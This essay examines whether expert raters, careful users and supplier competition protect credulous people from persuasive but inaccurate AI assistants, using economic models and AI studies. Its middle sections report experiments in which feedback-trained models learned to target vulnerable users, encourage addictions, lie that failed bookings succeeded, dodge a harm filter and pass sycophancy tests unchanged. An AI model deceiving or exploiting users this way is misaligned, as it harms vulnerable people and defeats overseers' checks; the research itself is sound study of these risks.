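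A few good test questions can screen out most of the raters who would be misled. If the pass mark is seven out of ten, and the questions are as misleading as the ibuprofen one, about 99% of the pharmacists would pass and about 1% of the other raters. Pharmacists would then make up 96% of the pool, but the developer would lose about four-fifths of its workforce, so it might prefer to keep all the raters and weight their judgements by their scores. Either way, the experts have to write the test only once, and it affects every comparison the raters later judge.

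The questions used to test raters must contain persuasive mistakes. If ordinary raters could answer 80% of the questions correctly, 88% of those raters would pass, and the test would exclude few people other than careless raters. A good score on questions about drug interactions also wouldn't show that a rater can judge legal advice.

Often there is no settled answer to test raters against. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that checking raters against experts works poorly for preferences, because two competent people can legitimately prefer different replies. They propose monitoring each rater's self-consistency instead. This would catch the person who gave the greeting 10, 50 and 100, but not someone who fell for the same fluent answer every time. The method can detect random errors but almost no errors that raters share. Where facts are at stake, as with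 ibuprofen, known answers are the better check.

Hossain and colleagues suggest another use for a small trusted set. With it, the developer can find out which mistakes the judges share and choose a voting rule before applying that rule to new data. Their judges were AI systems, but the same check could show whether a larger human panel would help or hurt on a given subject.

### Asking raters what others will say

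The "surprisingly popular" rule is meant to identify a knowledgeable minority without questions whose answers are already known. Each rater picks an answer and also predicts what share of the other raters will pick it. The rule then selects the answer that was more popular than the raters predicted.

The method relies on the pharmacists knowing about the common mistake. Suppose the raters who chose the fluent answer think it is obviously right and expect only 20% of raters to choose the plain one. Those who chose the plain answer realise that many people will be fooled and expect 45% to choose it. The average prediction for the plain answer is then about 30%. It gets 42%, which is more than predicted, so it is "surprisingly popular" and wins, although most raters chose the fluent answer.

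The result is sensitive to those predictions. If the fluent answer's supporters had expected 40% to disagree with them, the average prediction would have been 42%, the same as the vote, and the rule couldn't have picked an answer. The rule also needs enough raters on each question to compare the percentages, so it doesn't suit preference data with two or three labels per comparison. It might be more useful for a few important questions.

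### Sending disputed items to experts

A developer can also save expert time by using it only where ordinary raters disagree. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) lists a simple form of this, having a person inspect only the items without a majority, among the standard ways to combine labels. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026), a study of content moderation, treats the quarter of items with the most disagreement among human raters as most in need of review. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes a study that uses disagreement among several language models to direct experts' attention when they revise a labelling guide.

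Referring split decisions to an expert works surprisingly well in the ibuprofen example. Suppose three raters judge each comparison, each with a probability p = 0.42 of being right, and a pharmacist decides whenever they aren't unanimous. The three will split 73% of the time, agree on the wrong answer 20% of the time and agree on the correct one 7% of the time. If the pharmacist is right on 90% of the cases she sees, the final label is correct 73% of the time, compared with 38% for a majority vote. She would have to judge nearly three-quarters of these comparisons, but few ordinary ones would reach her if the raters were right about those nearly all the time.

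The benefit disappears if the fluent answer is more persuasive. If only 10% of raters resist it, all three will agree on the wrong answer 73% of the time, and the pharmacist will never see those cases. The final label will be correct only 24% of the time. Disagreement therefore usually reveals answers that fool about half of the raters but misses most of those that fool nearly everyone. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* reports that disagreement among AI judges is also an unreliable warning, because they make the same mistakes.

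A developer can partly make up for this by also sending the pharmacist a random sample of the unanimous verdicts. She would correct only the few she saw, but her corrections would show how often unanimous raters are wrong and on which subjects. If many of the errors concerned drug interactions, the developer could send her every question on that subject, whether or not the raters agreed.

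## Do careful users still protect others when the AI can tell them apart?

Experts can also protect other people through what they buy, without rating anything for a developer. If a hospital threatens to drop an assistant over its ibuprofen mistake, that protects the woman only if the supplier sells her the same product. But an AI assistant can write a different answer for each user, so she may not get the correction.

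### How careful shoppers lower everyone's prices

Economists first studied this kind of protection in markets where only some shoppers know what each shop charges (Salop and Stiglitz, 1977; Varian, 1980). *Search and Ripoff Externalities* (Armstrong, 2015) sets out Varian's model and the later work that built on it.

Suppose that several shops sell an identical item, which costs them nothing and is worth 1 to every customer. A share σ of customers are careful and buy from the cheapest shop. The rest walk into a shop at random and buy there. If nobody compares prices, every shop charges 1. If everybody does, the shops undercut one another until the price reaches zero. When only some customers compare, any predictable price invites a rival to charge slightly less, so the shops vary their prices at random. With n shops, and F(p) as the probability that a shop charges p or less, the pattern of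 prices satisfies

[σ(1 − F(p))^(n−1) + (1 − σ)/n] × p = (1 − σ)/n.

The left side is what a shop earns at price p. It always sells to its share of the random customers, and it also wins all the careful ones if every rival charges more. The right side is what it could earn by giving up on the careful customers and charging the others 1. The two must be equal at every price that the shops actually use. The formula gives these average prices:

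| Share of careful customers | Careful pay (2 shops) | Others pay (2 shops) | Careful pay (4 shops) | Others pay (4 shops) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 80% | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.45 |

When more customers compare prices, everyone pays less, including those who never compare. But adding shops helps only the customers who compare. Each shop becomes less likely to be the cheapest, so it focuses on making money from customers who choose a shop at random.

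Careful customers can still protect credulous ones when a persuasive adviser is involved. Armstrong describes a version of the model in which the adviser earns commission and steers credulous customers to the most expensive seller. Careful customers ignore him, which still improves the deal for everyone because all customers face the same list of prices.

However, careful customers may become scarce if comparing prices takes effort. People don't consider the benefit to others when deciding whether to compare, so too few do it. In one of Armstrong's examples, comparing costs a customer 0.05, about 95% of customers do it, and the average outlay is about 0.10. A regulator then caps the price at 0.25 to protect the unlucky few who pay much more. Under the cap, comparing saves too little to be worth the effort, so everyone stops and every shop charges 0.25. Users of AI assistants might likewise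 check less if they assume experts are checking for them.

### One version for everyone, or one for each user

The same reasoning applies to accuracy. Suppose a supplier earns 10 from each customer, and making the assistant accurate costs 2 per customer. Careful users will buy only an accurate version, while credulous users will buy either that or a cheaper one that is merely persuasive.

If everyone must get the same version, the accurate one earns 8 from every customer. The persuasive one earns 10, but only from the credulous. With a share s of careful users, accuracy pays when

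8 ≥ 10(1 − s), or s ≥ 20%.

In general, the threshold share of careful users is the cost of accuracy divided by the revenue from a customer. Careful users only need to be worth more to the supplier than it would save by being inaccurate. They don't need to be a majority, unlike careful raters, who must outvote the others when a developer pools their labels.

The table shows the supplier's profit from 100 customers.

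| Share of careful users | Accurate version for all | Persuasive version for all | A different version for each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | 900 | 980 |
| 20% | 800 | 800 | 960 |
| 40% | 800 | 600 | 920 |
| 90% | 800 | 100 | 820 |

Serving each group its own version always earns the most. Credulous users then get the persuasive version whatever the share of careful users, and the hospital's complaint improves only the hospital's answers. Armstrong has a similar case in which the two groups don't affect each other at all. A lucky charm for picking lottery numbers costs careful people nothing because they don't buy it, but their good sense doesn't help those who do. (Personalisation can also benefit users when suppliers compete for them, but this example has only one supplier.)

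The supplier can treat careful and credulous users differently only if the AI can tell them apart. Suppose that 30% of users are careful and the AI classifies each user correctly 80% of the time. Only about 10% of the users it classifies as credulous are careful, which is below the 20% threshold, so the supplier does best to give that whole group the persuasive version. If the AI were correct only 60% of the time, about 22% of that group would be careful. That is above the threshold, so the supplier would do better to give everyone the accurate version. Credulous users therefore lose their protection once the AI can identify them accurately enough.

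The example also assumes that accuracy costs extra for every user. Much of the cost of an accurate AI model comes from training it, so a supplier that has already trained one to satisfy hospitals could offer the same accuracy to everyone at little extra cost. It would then have a reason to give credulous users a persuasive version only if they liked that version better. Some evidence suggests that people like being agreed with. In two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants, people who discussed personal conflicts with a sycophantic AI became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends, but they rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again (Cheng, 2025).

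### Careful users who gain at others' expense

Careful customers help others by leaving a supplier that treats people badly. But they have no reason to leave if the supplier treats only other customers badly and this pays for their own good deal. Gabaix and Laibson describe such a market in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006), with printers and expensive ink as one example.

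Suppose a printer costs £100 to make and its maker earns £20 on overpriced ink from every buyer who didn't think about ink. Half the buyers are careful and get their ink elsewhere, which costs them £5 in trouble. The average buyer brings in £10 from ink, so competition pushes the price of the printer down to £90. Careful buyers pay £95 in all, including the trouble, and the others pay £110.

An honest rival that sells a £100 printer with fairly priced ink attracts neither group. Careful buyers are better off paying £95, and credulous ones think they are comparing £90 with £100. The rival could advertise the truth about ink, but the people it taught would then buy the £90 printer and get their ink elsewhere. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing" and show that such hidden charges can persist even in highly competitive markets where advertising is free.

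A larger share of careful buyers would make this market worse for both groups, at least at first. If their share rose from 50% to 70%, ink sales would bring in less money to subsidise the printer, and its price would rise to £94. The scheme would collapse only when more than three-quarters of buyers were careful, because the honest printer would then become the better deal for careful buyers.

An AI assistant that earned commissions could work in the same way. In the book-buying experiment by Salvi and colleagues, most people chose a sponsored book when a persuasive chatbot steered them towards one. If commissions on such purchases paid for a free assistant, users who ignored its recommendations would get good service at other people's expense and would have little reason to complain.

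Both models hold the number of careful customers fixed, but people may become more careful when they have more to lose. *The Depth and Reach of Exploitation* (Balzer and Young, 2026) adds this to a model of a single seller. Each customer can make the effort to understand a contract, and does so if the loss she would avoid outweighs the effort. The seller therefore has to choose between taking a lot from a few customers and taking less from many.

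Suppose that x in every 20 customers see through a hidden charge of £x. The seller earns £x(1 − x/20) per customer, which is highest at a charge of £10, when half the customers see through it. If the number of credulous customers stayed the same whatever the charge, the seller would charge as much as it could. So the customers who might become careful keep the charge lower for those who never will.

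Teaching people can weaken this protection. Suppose a campaign explains the charge to the 15 customers in 20 who find it easiest to understand. The remaining five would see through it only if it exceeded £15, so the seller raises it from £10 to £15. Fewer people pay, but each pays more. Balzer and Young prove that the increase can be large enough to leave customers worse off overall. They also find that competition can worsen exploitation, because a firm that holds back loses its credulous customers to a rival with a more tempting contract.

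The model assumes that customers have some sense of how much their carelessness harms them. The researchers acknowledge that this is in tension with customers being unaware of their mistake, and suggest that people may know in general that they make such mistakes, or may learn from experience. That is plausible for credit-card interest, which appears on a bill, but less so for medical advice, because a man whose kidneys slowly get worse may never connect the damage to an assistant's answer.

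### Training an assistant on vulnerable users

Training on users' feedback might produce a persuasive version for credulous users even if the supplier doesn't design one. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this with simulated users. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. Another AI model played each user and rated the assistant's replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers trained the assistant towards the best-rated sixteenth of conversations and away from the worst-rated sixteenth.

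They used four settings:

- In the therapy setting, users described a problem such as drinking, gambling or violence, and many wanted permission to continue.
- In the booking setting, users asked for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event booking, but the booking tool always failed and they couldn't see the error.
- In the advice setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking.
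- In the politics setting, users asked questions that revealed their political views.

At first, every user was "gameable", meaning that harmful behavior could earn a good rating from them. Within a few rounds, the assistant learned to behave this way. It encouraged addictions, left out the dangers of smoking, agreed with extreme political views and claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. One trained model told a pharmacist with a gambling problem that taking medicines from work to sell was only a temporary loan. Three models from Google's Gemma 2 family did the same, the largest of which was more than three times the size of the Llama model.

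The researchers then set up the experiment so that most therapy users responded well to honest advice. The assistant could read a short profile of each user, and the gameable users' profiles included traits such as trusting the chatbot too much. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

A careful minority of raters can't change which reply a reward model scores higher when the majority outvotes it, but here even a 98% majority of users failed to protect the rest. Training could raise each group's ratings separately instead of finding one reply that suited both on average, and users who wanted good advice had no reason to object because they kept getting it. The training method may also have contributed to this. A typical round had 160 conversations, about three of which would have been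 with gameable users if they were 2% of the total. Because the researchers trained only on the ten best and ten worst conversations, those three could have had a large influence if their ratings were unusually high.

Because profiles describing people as gullible might have made the task too easy, Williams and colleagues tried other cues in groups where half of the users were gameable. When the only difference was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, the assistant learned to target those who liked red, and did so faster than it had with the gullibility profiles. When there was no profile and the users' messages were hard to tell apart, the assistant struggled in conversations where it replied once but succeeded when it replied twice.

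In the hardest test, both groups began with identical messages, so the assistant could tell users apart only by how the conversation went. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and in 20% with the others. A real supplier whose assistant harmed careful customers that often would annoy many of them, which might give it a reason to stop. No test combined these harder cues with a vulnerable group of only 2%, so the most striking result depends on fairly explicit profiles. Such profiles are realistic, though, for assistants that remember facts about their users.

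Paid raters protect others better than careful users do in this respect, because the assistant usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge its answer. It has to use tactics that work on raters in general, so a careful rater's judgement affects the answers everyone gets. This advantage disappears when raters hold their own conversations with the assistant, because what they write can reveal who they are.

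### Filters and safety training

Williams and colleagues tried two common safeguards. The first, mixing standard safety examples into the training, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when those examples made up as much as 75% of the data.

As a second safeguard, the researchers had another model, GPT-4o-mini, filter out harmful conversations before the assistant could learn from them. They tried four versions of the filter, including one that used written principles and one that scored harm on a five-point scale. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every setting. For therapy and politics, filtering removed most of the obviously harmful conversations, but the assistant still learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones that remained.

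The booking setting shows how a filter can make a problem harder to find. After filtering, the assistant stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and began talking users out of booking instead, for example by questioning whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. The researchers had told the filter that users couldn't see the errors and that hiding them was deceptive, but the filter often missed this subtler evasion.

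Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity also missed most of the harm. The most harmful assistants often scored about the same as the original model, and the assistant that targeted 2% of users scored no differently. Adding safety examples improved the scores without fixing the behavior. An expert who tests an assistant by asking her own questions could easily be reassured in the same way, because the assistant would give her the answers it gives to people like her.

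A pharmacist checking what an AI tells other people could do better by posing as them. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, argue that models' answers to standard political questionnaires depend partly on who the model infers is asking. If the same is true of medical questions, a pharmacist who wants to know what a worried daughter would be told about ibuprofen has to ask as the daughter would.

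### Which models target users

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) repeated three of the settings with 11 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They added users who weren't gameable to the advice and politics settings, so that half the users in every setting were gameable. A separate AI judge scored how strongly each reply encouraged harm or, in politics, agreed with the user's ideology. The researchers then measured how much higher the scores were for gameable users than for others.

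In the therapy setting, larger models targeted vulnerable users less. The correlation between size and targeting was −0.84, where −1 would mean that every larger model targeted them less than every smaller one. In the advice and politics settings, larger models targeted vulnerable users more, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.72.

To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the advice setting step by step until it resembled the therapy one. Telling the model that it was a therapist was alone enough to stop larger models from tending to do worse. Larger models did clearly better only when the profiles stated that users were vulnerable and both groups wrote in the same style. Larger models seem to respond more cautiously to an explicit warning that someone is vulnerable, but they also seem better at detecting when someone merely sounds eager for approval, and at exploiting it.

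Earlier safety training explained much of why the larger models targeted users less in the therapy setting. Two mid-sized models without it targeted users about as much as the smallest models with it. But the models' replies before training didn't predict which ones would start targeting users. Three of the five models in one family showed no difference between the two groups of users before training and a large difference afterwards.

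The training method probably matters too. Eshuijs and colleagues had the model write five replies to the same message and rewarded the better ones, so it could learn only from behavior it already produced fairly often. Williams and colleagues selected the best-rated conversations from a large batch, which gives a rare harmful reply more chance to influence training. In the newer experiment, models could also earn high ratings safely, for instance by asking the user a question. Training on feedback from a mix of users can therefore lead to targeting, but it does not always do so.

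### What simulated users can show

Experiments with simulated users provide good evidence about the training process. They show that an assistant can learn in training to identify users who reward harmful replies, even from a cue as arbitrary as a favourite colour, and that filters and tests can miss this behaviour. The researchers couldn't easily have run these experiments on people, because they would have had to let an assistant encourage real addictions.

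But the researchers decided how the simulated users would respond, so the experiments can't show how many real people would reward such replies. Williams and colleagues concede that some details are unrealistic. In the advice setting, for instance, users who took up a harmful habit had a good experience and then rated the assistant more highly. They argue that their result matters if even a small minority of people give such feedback. Cheng's results suggest that many people do reward flattery, but liking a reply that takes one's side in a quarrel is very different from rewarding encouragement to steal.

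Real users can also discover a lie after the conversation ends. Someone who was falsely told that their flight was booked will find out at the airport and may give the assistant a bad rating or stop using it. The simulated conversations ended after one or two replies, so they left this out. Such feedback would discourage lies about bookings more than it would discourage bad advice whose effects are slow or hard to trace.

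The follow-up's measurements are better supported than its simulated ratings. Its three authors scored 150 replies without knowing which model wrote them, and the AI judge agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with one another. But the AI that played the users agreed poorly with a second AI model about how satisfied a user would be.

### Why better-informed people may get better advice

An assistant could also give different people different advice because it was designed to take account of how they feel. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) analyses an AI that knows more than the person it advises and values both accuracy and how well off that person feels, so it has a reason to tilt its advice towards what the person would like to believe. In the model, better-informed people get more informative and less tilted advice. People who recognise the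 tilt interpret the advice better, but their awareness can make the AI's messages less informative.

A simpler model than theirs shows how both results can arise. Suppose that the woman asks how risky ibuprofen is on a scale from 0 to 10. The true risk is θ, the AI states a risk m, and she ends up believing that the risk is b. She would like it to be t. The AI chooses m to minimise

(m − θ)² + λ(b − t)²,

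where λ is the importance of pleasing her. If she takes the answer at face value, then b = m, and the AI's best answer is

m = (θ + λt) / (1 + λ).

With λ = 0.2, the stated risk changes by only 0.83 points for each one-point change in the true risk. If the true risk rises from 2 to 8, the stated risk rises by 5 points instead of 6.

A pharmacist has her own knowledge and might give the AI's answer only half the weight. Shading the truth would then change her belief less, so the AI would gain less from it. For each one-point change in the true risk, the risk it states would change by 0.95 points. The AI would therefore answer her more honestly than it answers the woman, even if she didn't ask it to.

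Now suppose the woman has no medical knowledge but realises that the AI softens its answers. She corrects for this by treating a small rise in the stated risk as a larger rise in the true risk. Each word then has a stronger effect on what she believes, so the AI has more reason to soften its answers further. Once the two have adjusted to each other, the stated risk changes by only 0.72 points for each point of true risk. She could still work out the true risk if the AI gave precise numbers, but real advice comes in words such as "some risk", and smaller differences in wording make the true risk harder to work out.

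Careful users therefore don't necessarily improve the advice, even for themselves, and an expert's good experience with an assistant may be weak evidence of what others receive. Egorov and Sonin also find that distortion does the most damage when what people want to believe differs from what they already believe. If this result carries over from politics to medicine, it would apply to someone who hopes that ibuprofen is safe but suspects that it isn't. The researchers suggest testing an AI by varying a user's stated wishes and prior beliefs separately, which lets a tester estimate how closely the advice follows the facts, even without being able to change the facts.

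Evidence that existing assistants adapt their political answers is easier to find than evidence that this misleads people. *AI Pandering* tested ChatGPT and Grok with made-up users and found that pandering began quickly and was strongest for users with extreme views. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) shows in a formal model that even a perfectly rational user can become dangerously confident in a false belief after long conversations with a sycophantic chatbot.

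With real participants, however, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that a mildly sycophantic AI made people's choices less polarised and improved their accuracy on questions with correct answers. Only 6 of the 249 experts asked for a forecast predicted that sycophancy would push people towards polarisation but that using the AI would still leave them less polarised. The researchers think the AI mentioned considerations people would otherwise have missed, and that this outweighed the flattery. An assistant can tilt its advice and still leave people better informed than they would be without it, though less well informed than they could be.

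### Shoppers without an assistant

*Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) is the newest test of spillover protection between people who use AI assistants and people who don't. It simulated a car-rental market in which language models played the customers, their assistants and six sellers. The sellers advertised rates of about $70 a day, below their cost of $80, and made up the difference with two charges buried in the contract. Customers paid one for returning the car without enough fuel and the other for an extra included by default, which the customer or an assistant could cancel online.

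These are the hidden charges that Gabaix and Laibson warned about. If assistants help half the customers avoid a charge, sellers may raise the advertised rate for everyone, and people without assistants would pay both the charge and the higher rate. Before running the full simulation, Huang and Xiao built a simpler one with fixed rules for how customers and sellers behave. It predicted that people without assistants would pay $3.60 more a day.

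In the full simulation, customers with assistants saved $13.70 a day when sellers couldn't respond and $8.70 after sellers adapted by raising their daily rate by $4.40 and lowering the hidden charges. People without assistants paid only $0.38 more, which was within the $0.94 margin of error, so there was no detectable harm to them. They paid the higher rate, but the share of their rentals that included a charge for the unwanted extra fell by 30 percentage points because some sellers had dropped it.

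This average combines runs with somewhat different results. The first ten markets showed a burden of $1.71, just large enough to be statistically distinguishable from zero, while the next twenty showed a saving of $0.28, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Before running the later markets, Huang and Xiao had announced how they would combine the results. But one passage of the paper describes the later markets as still running, although the main results include them.

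The result also depended on how the sellers behaved. When a second family of models played every role, people without assistants saved $4.70 a day. When the customers followed fixed rules and never read their contracts, people without assistants paid about $5.60 more, although that estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. The main simulation's customers opened the fine print on about 82% of days, while only 0.1% to 1% of real shoppers do so in field studies. People without assistants may therefore do better in the simulation than they would in a real market.

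The simulation's result is a poor guide to AI advice because its rules kept sellers from knowing which customers had assistants, so they couldn't drop a charge only for those customers. An AI giving advice has the user's own words, and often a record of earlier conversations, which might let it tell careful users from others.

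## In theory, does competition between AI suppliers reward accuracy?

Competition might push AI suppliers towards accuracy, because a user who catches an assistant in a mistake can switch to a competing one. But a user who can't recognise mistakes may switch to whichever assistant is most persuasive. Economists have built models that support each prediction, and these differ mainly in how well users can judge what suppliers tell them.

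### One biased adviser

Suppose a doctor must choose between two drugs, A and B, for each patient. Drug A is better for 30% of patients and drug B for the other 70%, but she can't tell which patients are which. Without advice, her best option is to prescribe B to everyone, which is right 70% of the time. The company that makes A wants her to prescribe it as often as possible, and offers her an AI assistant that can identify the better drug for each patient.

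An assistant that always told the truth would lead the doctor to prescribe A to 30% of patients, but the company can get her to prescribe it more often. Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), which introduced these models, assumes that the sender commits to a policy in advance and that the receiver knows the policy. Under these assumptions, the company's best policy is to recommend A for every patient who needs it and for three in seven of those who don't. Out of 100 patients, the assistant recommends A for 60, of whom 30 need it, and correctly recommends B for the other 40. The doctor knows that a recommendation of A is right only half the time, but that is just enough for her to follow it.

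The doctor is now right about 70 patients in 100, the same as with no assistant, while the company sells twice as much as it would by being honest. She does no worse than she would alone because she knows the company's policy and could always ignore the assistant. If she believed every recommendation, the company could recommend A for everyone, and she would be right about only 30 patients.

Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, calculate how much such an adviser can help when there are many things to get right. In their model, a user answers n yes-or-no questions and wants as many correct answers as possible. The adviser knows all the answers and wants her to say yes as often as possible. If she would get R₀ right on average without advice, then under any policy that is best for the adviser she gets at most

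(n + R₀) / 2.

The adviser can therefore at most halve her mistakes. If she would get 7 out of 10 right alone, she could get at most 8.5 with the adviser. She can always get at least half right alone, so the adviser can never raise her score by more than 50%.

The proof relies on the fact that the two goals conflict. If the adviser persuades her to say yes more often than yes is correct, some of her answers must be wrong. The adviser can always get a fair number of these extra yeses by showing her the true list of answers beside a randomly drawn one, without revealing which is which. She then accepts any yes on either list, because it has at least an even chance of being true.

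The user often gains nothing. When the answers are independent, the adviser can treat each question as the company treated each patient, which leaves the user no better off. The adviser has less freedom when the answers are related, because advice on one question also reveals something about the others. Yachbes and Tardos found a case with six related questions in which the user's score rises by about 26%, so the largest possible gain is between about 26% and 50%. These results all assume that the user reasons perfectly and knows the adviser's policy.

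### Rivals who can't forge evidence

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Milgrom and Roberts studied companies that can withhold evidence but can't forge it. A sceptical buyer who faces only one company can still learn everything it knows. If she knows the company has a test result but it doesn't show her, she assumes the worst, so a company with any better result gains by showing it. A credulous buyer draws no conclusion from silence, so the company can show her the good results and hide the bad ones.

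Rival companies can protect even a credulous buyer. If one drug company hides a trial in which its drug did badly, a rival will show it to the buyer, who only has to read what she is shown. But this works only if the companies' interests are opposed enough that, whenever she is about to choose wrongly, some company has the evidence that would correct her and gains from showing it. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that competition is not generally enough to inform an unsophisticated buyer.

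A company that sold paracetamol would have good reason to tell the woman from the earlier example how ibuprofen might affect her father's kidneys. Suppliers of AI assistants usually don't profit from which painkiller she chooses. If they all want her to like their answers, and she likes reassurance, none of them gains by correcting another's reassuring mistake.

AI assistants can also make false claims. The models that Wei and colleagues trained to persuade a juror invented evidence, and a non-expert often can't tell it from real evidence. The ban on forgery holds only if someone can detect and penalize false claims. Experts could do that without advising the buyer.

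Gentzkow and Kamenica's *Competition in Persuasion* (2016) again assumes that the receiver knows each sender's policy. In this model, competing senders may reveal less than they would if they colluded, but they reveal at least as much if each can add any further information to what the others reveal. If A's and B's assistants both tell the doctor everything, neither can change the outcome by withholding information, because she would still learn it from the other. Full disclosure is therefore stable.

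This guarantee is weak when the rivals want to hide the same thing. Suppose both drugs can damage the liver, and both companies would rather the doctor didn't consider a third treatment. If the companies colluded, they would keep quiet about the liver. Competition is only guaranteed to reveal at least as much as collusion would, so it may not reveal the liver risk either. A credulous doctor also doesn't know how much to discount what each assistant does reveal.

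### Biases that cancel out

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to competing AI assistants. In its model, every supplier's aims can differ from the user's, as long as some weighted average of the suppliers' aims matches hers. The set of all weighted averages of the suppliers' aims is called their convex hull.

Collina and colleagues give the example of drug companies that sponsor AI assistants for doctors. Suppose one company makes drug A and another makes drug B. The doctor scores 1 when she prescribes the better drug and 0 otherwise. Each company also scores 1 when she prescribes the better drug, plus 2 whenever she prescribes its own.

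| Better drug | Prescribed drug | Doctor | Maker of A | Maker of B | Average of the two makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| A | B | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | A | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| B | B | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Each company prefers to sell its own drug even when the other company's drug is better. But the average of the two companies' scores is always the doctor's score plus 1, so ranking the outcomes by that average gives the doctor's own ranking.

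In general, write u(a, y) for the user's payoff from action a when the truth is y, and Uᵢ(a, y) for supplier i's payoff. The condition is that some weights wᵢ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and some constant c satisfy

|Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every a and y. The number ε measures the remaining mismatch, which is zero for the two drug companies.

The first of the paper's three main theorems covers a user who can consult every assistant. If a perfectly loyal assistant could teach her which action is best, then she does as well as she would with that assistant, to within 2ε, in every Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no supplier can gain by changing only its own policy.

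Suppose A's assistant recommends A for 60 patients in 100, as before, and B's assistant reveals nothing. The doctor is right 70% of the time, the maker of A averages 1.9 points and the maker of B averages 1.5. If B's assistant started telling the truth, the doctor would always be right and the maker of B would average 2.4, so the maker of B has a reason to switch. For any set of suppliers that meets the condition exactly, the weighted average of their gains from the truth equals the user's gain. If the user would gain from the truth, at least one supplier would therefore gain by telling it.

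This works only if the suppliers react to one another. If each planned as though it were the doctor's only adviser, A's assistant would use the same policy and B's would stay silent, because she already prescribes B without advice. Even with two assistants, she would still be right only 70% of the time. Collina and colleagues prove the same point with a prosecutor and a defence lawyer who each try to sway a judge.

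The argument also fails if the doctor is credulous. The maker of B gains from honesty only if the doctor notices that its assistant has become reliable and changes her prescriptions. If she follows whichever assistant sounds more confident, the maker of B gains more by making its assistant sound more confident.

The second theorem allows for a user who makes mistakes. She reports her current estimates honestly at each turn and then chooses action a with a probability proportional to exp(λ × the payoff she expects from a). A larger λ makes her more likely to choose the action that seems best to her. The theorem also requires that her knowledge and the assistants' knowledge largely overlap, so that each is less useful once she has the other.

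Its guarantee is too loose to be useful in practice. For a choice between two actions, the published formula gives no guarantee above zero until the conversation has lasted more than ten quadrillion rounds. Real conversations may converge far sooner, but the theorem doesn't show that they do. The theorem also assumes a user who interprets the assistants correctly and then sometimes chooses at random. A credulous user's mistakes are different, because persuasive framing pushes them in a direction that suits the supplier.

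In the third theorem, the user tests all the assistants, works out how well she would do with each, and then uses only the best one. Hospitals do something similar when they run a trial before signing a contract. The user again does as well as she would with a loyal assistant, to within 2ε, and the theorem needs no further assumptions about who knows what. But the trial must measure how good her decisions are, because if it measures how much she likes the answers, suppliers are rewarded for pleasing her instead.

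### Do suppliers' biases really cancel out?

Collina and colleagues tested the condition by simulating suppliers that try but fail to match a user. They had a language model rephrase one instruction in 100 ways and used each version to score 1,000 moral scenarios. The best weighted combination of versions had about half the squared error of the best single version. For film ratings, where the target was real people's average rating, the combination reduced the error by about three-quarters. In survey data, weighted combinations of up to nine models also matched individual people's opinions better than any one model did.

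The test on moral scenarios is the weakest of these, because the "user" was the same AI model working from the original instruction. More generally, a match between scores doesn't show how suppliers would behave if they wanted to influence someone.

The film ratings also cast doubt on one reason for expecting the condition to hold. If every supplier aims at the user's interests but errs in a random direction, the errors should cancel out in a simple average. Even then, with two actions and two possible truths, the paper's formula requires about 254 independent assistants for a 95% chance that ε is at most 0.1. In the film test, the simple average of the versions was worse than the best single version, which suggests that many versions erred in the same direction.

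A bias that all suppliers share can't cancel out. If every supplier profits when users feel reassured, then every weighted average of the suppliers' objectives also favours reassurance, and there may be no average close to what the user wants. The drug companies are a favourable case because any sale one company gains is one the other loses.

The researchers also computed the equilibria of small simulated markets with up to six suppliers, in which the user picks the best assistant. The user always did at least as well as the theorem guaranteed, and adding a second supplier clearly improved her outcome in most cases. The simulated users knew exactly how much each assistant was worth to them.

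### Personal and uniform assistants

Careful users no longer protect credulous ones when a supplier can give the two groups different answers. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, a sequel that considers several users, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) find that personalized assistants can still be better for everyone.

Suppose two suppliers know the answer to a question that matters to Ann and Ben. Each user can act on an answer or play safe. The first supplier earns 1 point if Ann acts correctly and 3 points if Ben plays safe. The second earns 1 point if Ben acts correctly and 3 if Ann plays safe. If each supplier must tell both users the same thing, a supplier that reveals the answer gains 1 point but loses 3, so both stay silent. If personal assistants let suppliers tell each user something different, the first can inform Ann and the second can inform Ben.

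Collina and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They assume that each supplier's aims divide into separate parts for each user, and that each user's own aims match a weighted combination of the parts that concern her. Personal assistants then serve every user nearly as well as a loyal assistant would, in every equilibrium. The loyal assistant has only the information that the relevant suppliers have in common, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that users benefit from what only one supplier knows. Under the same assumptions, uniform assistants may give users no useful information.

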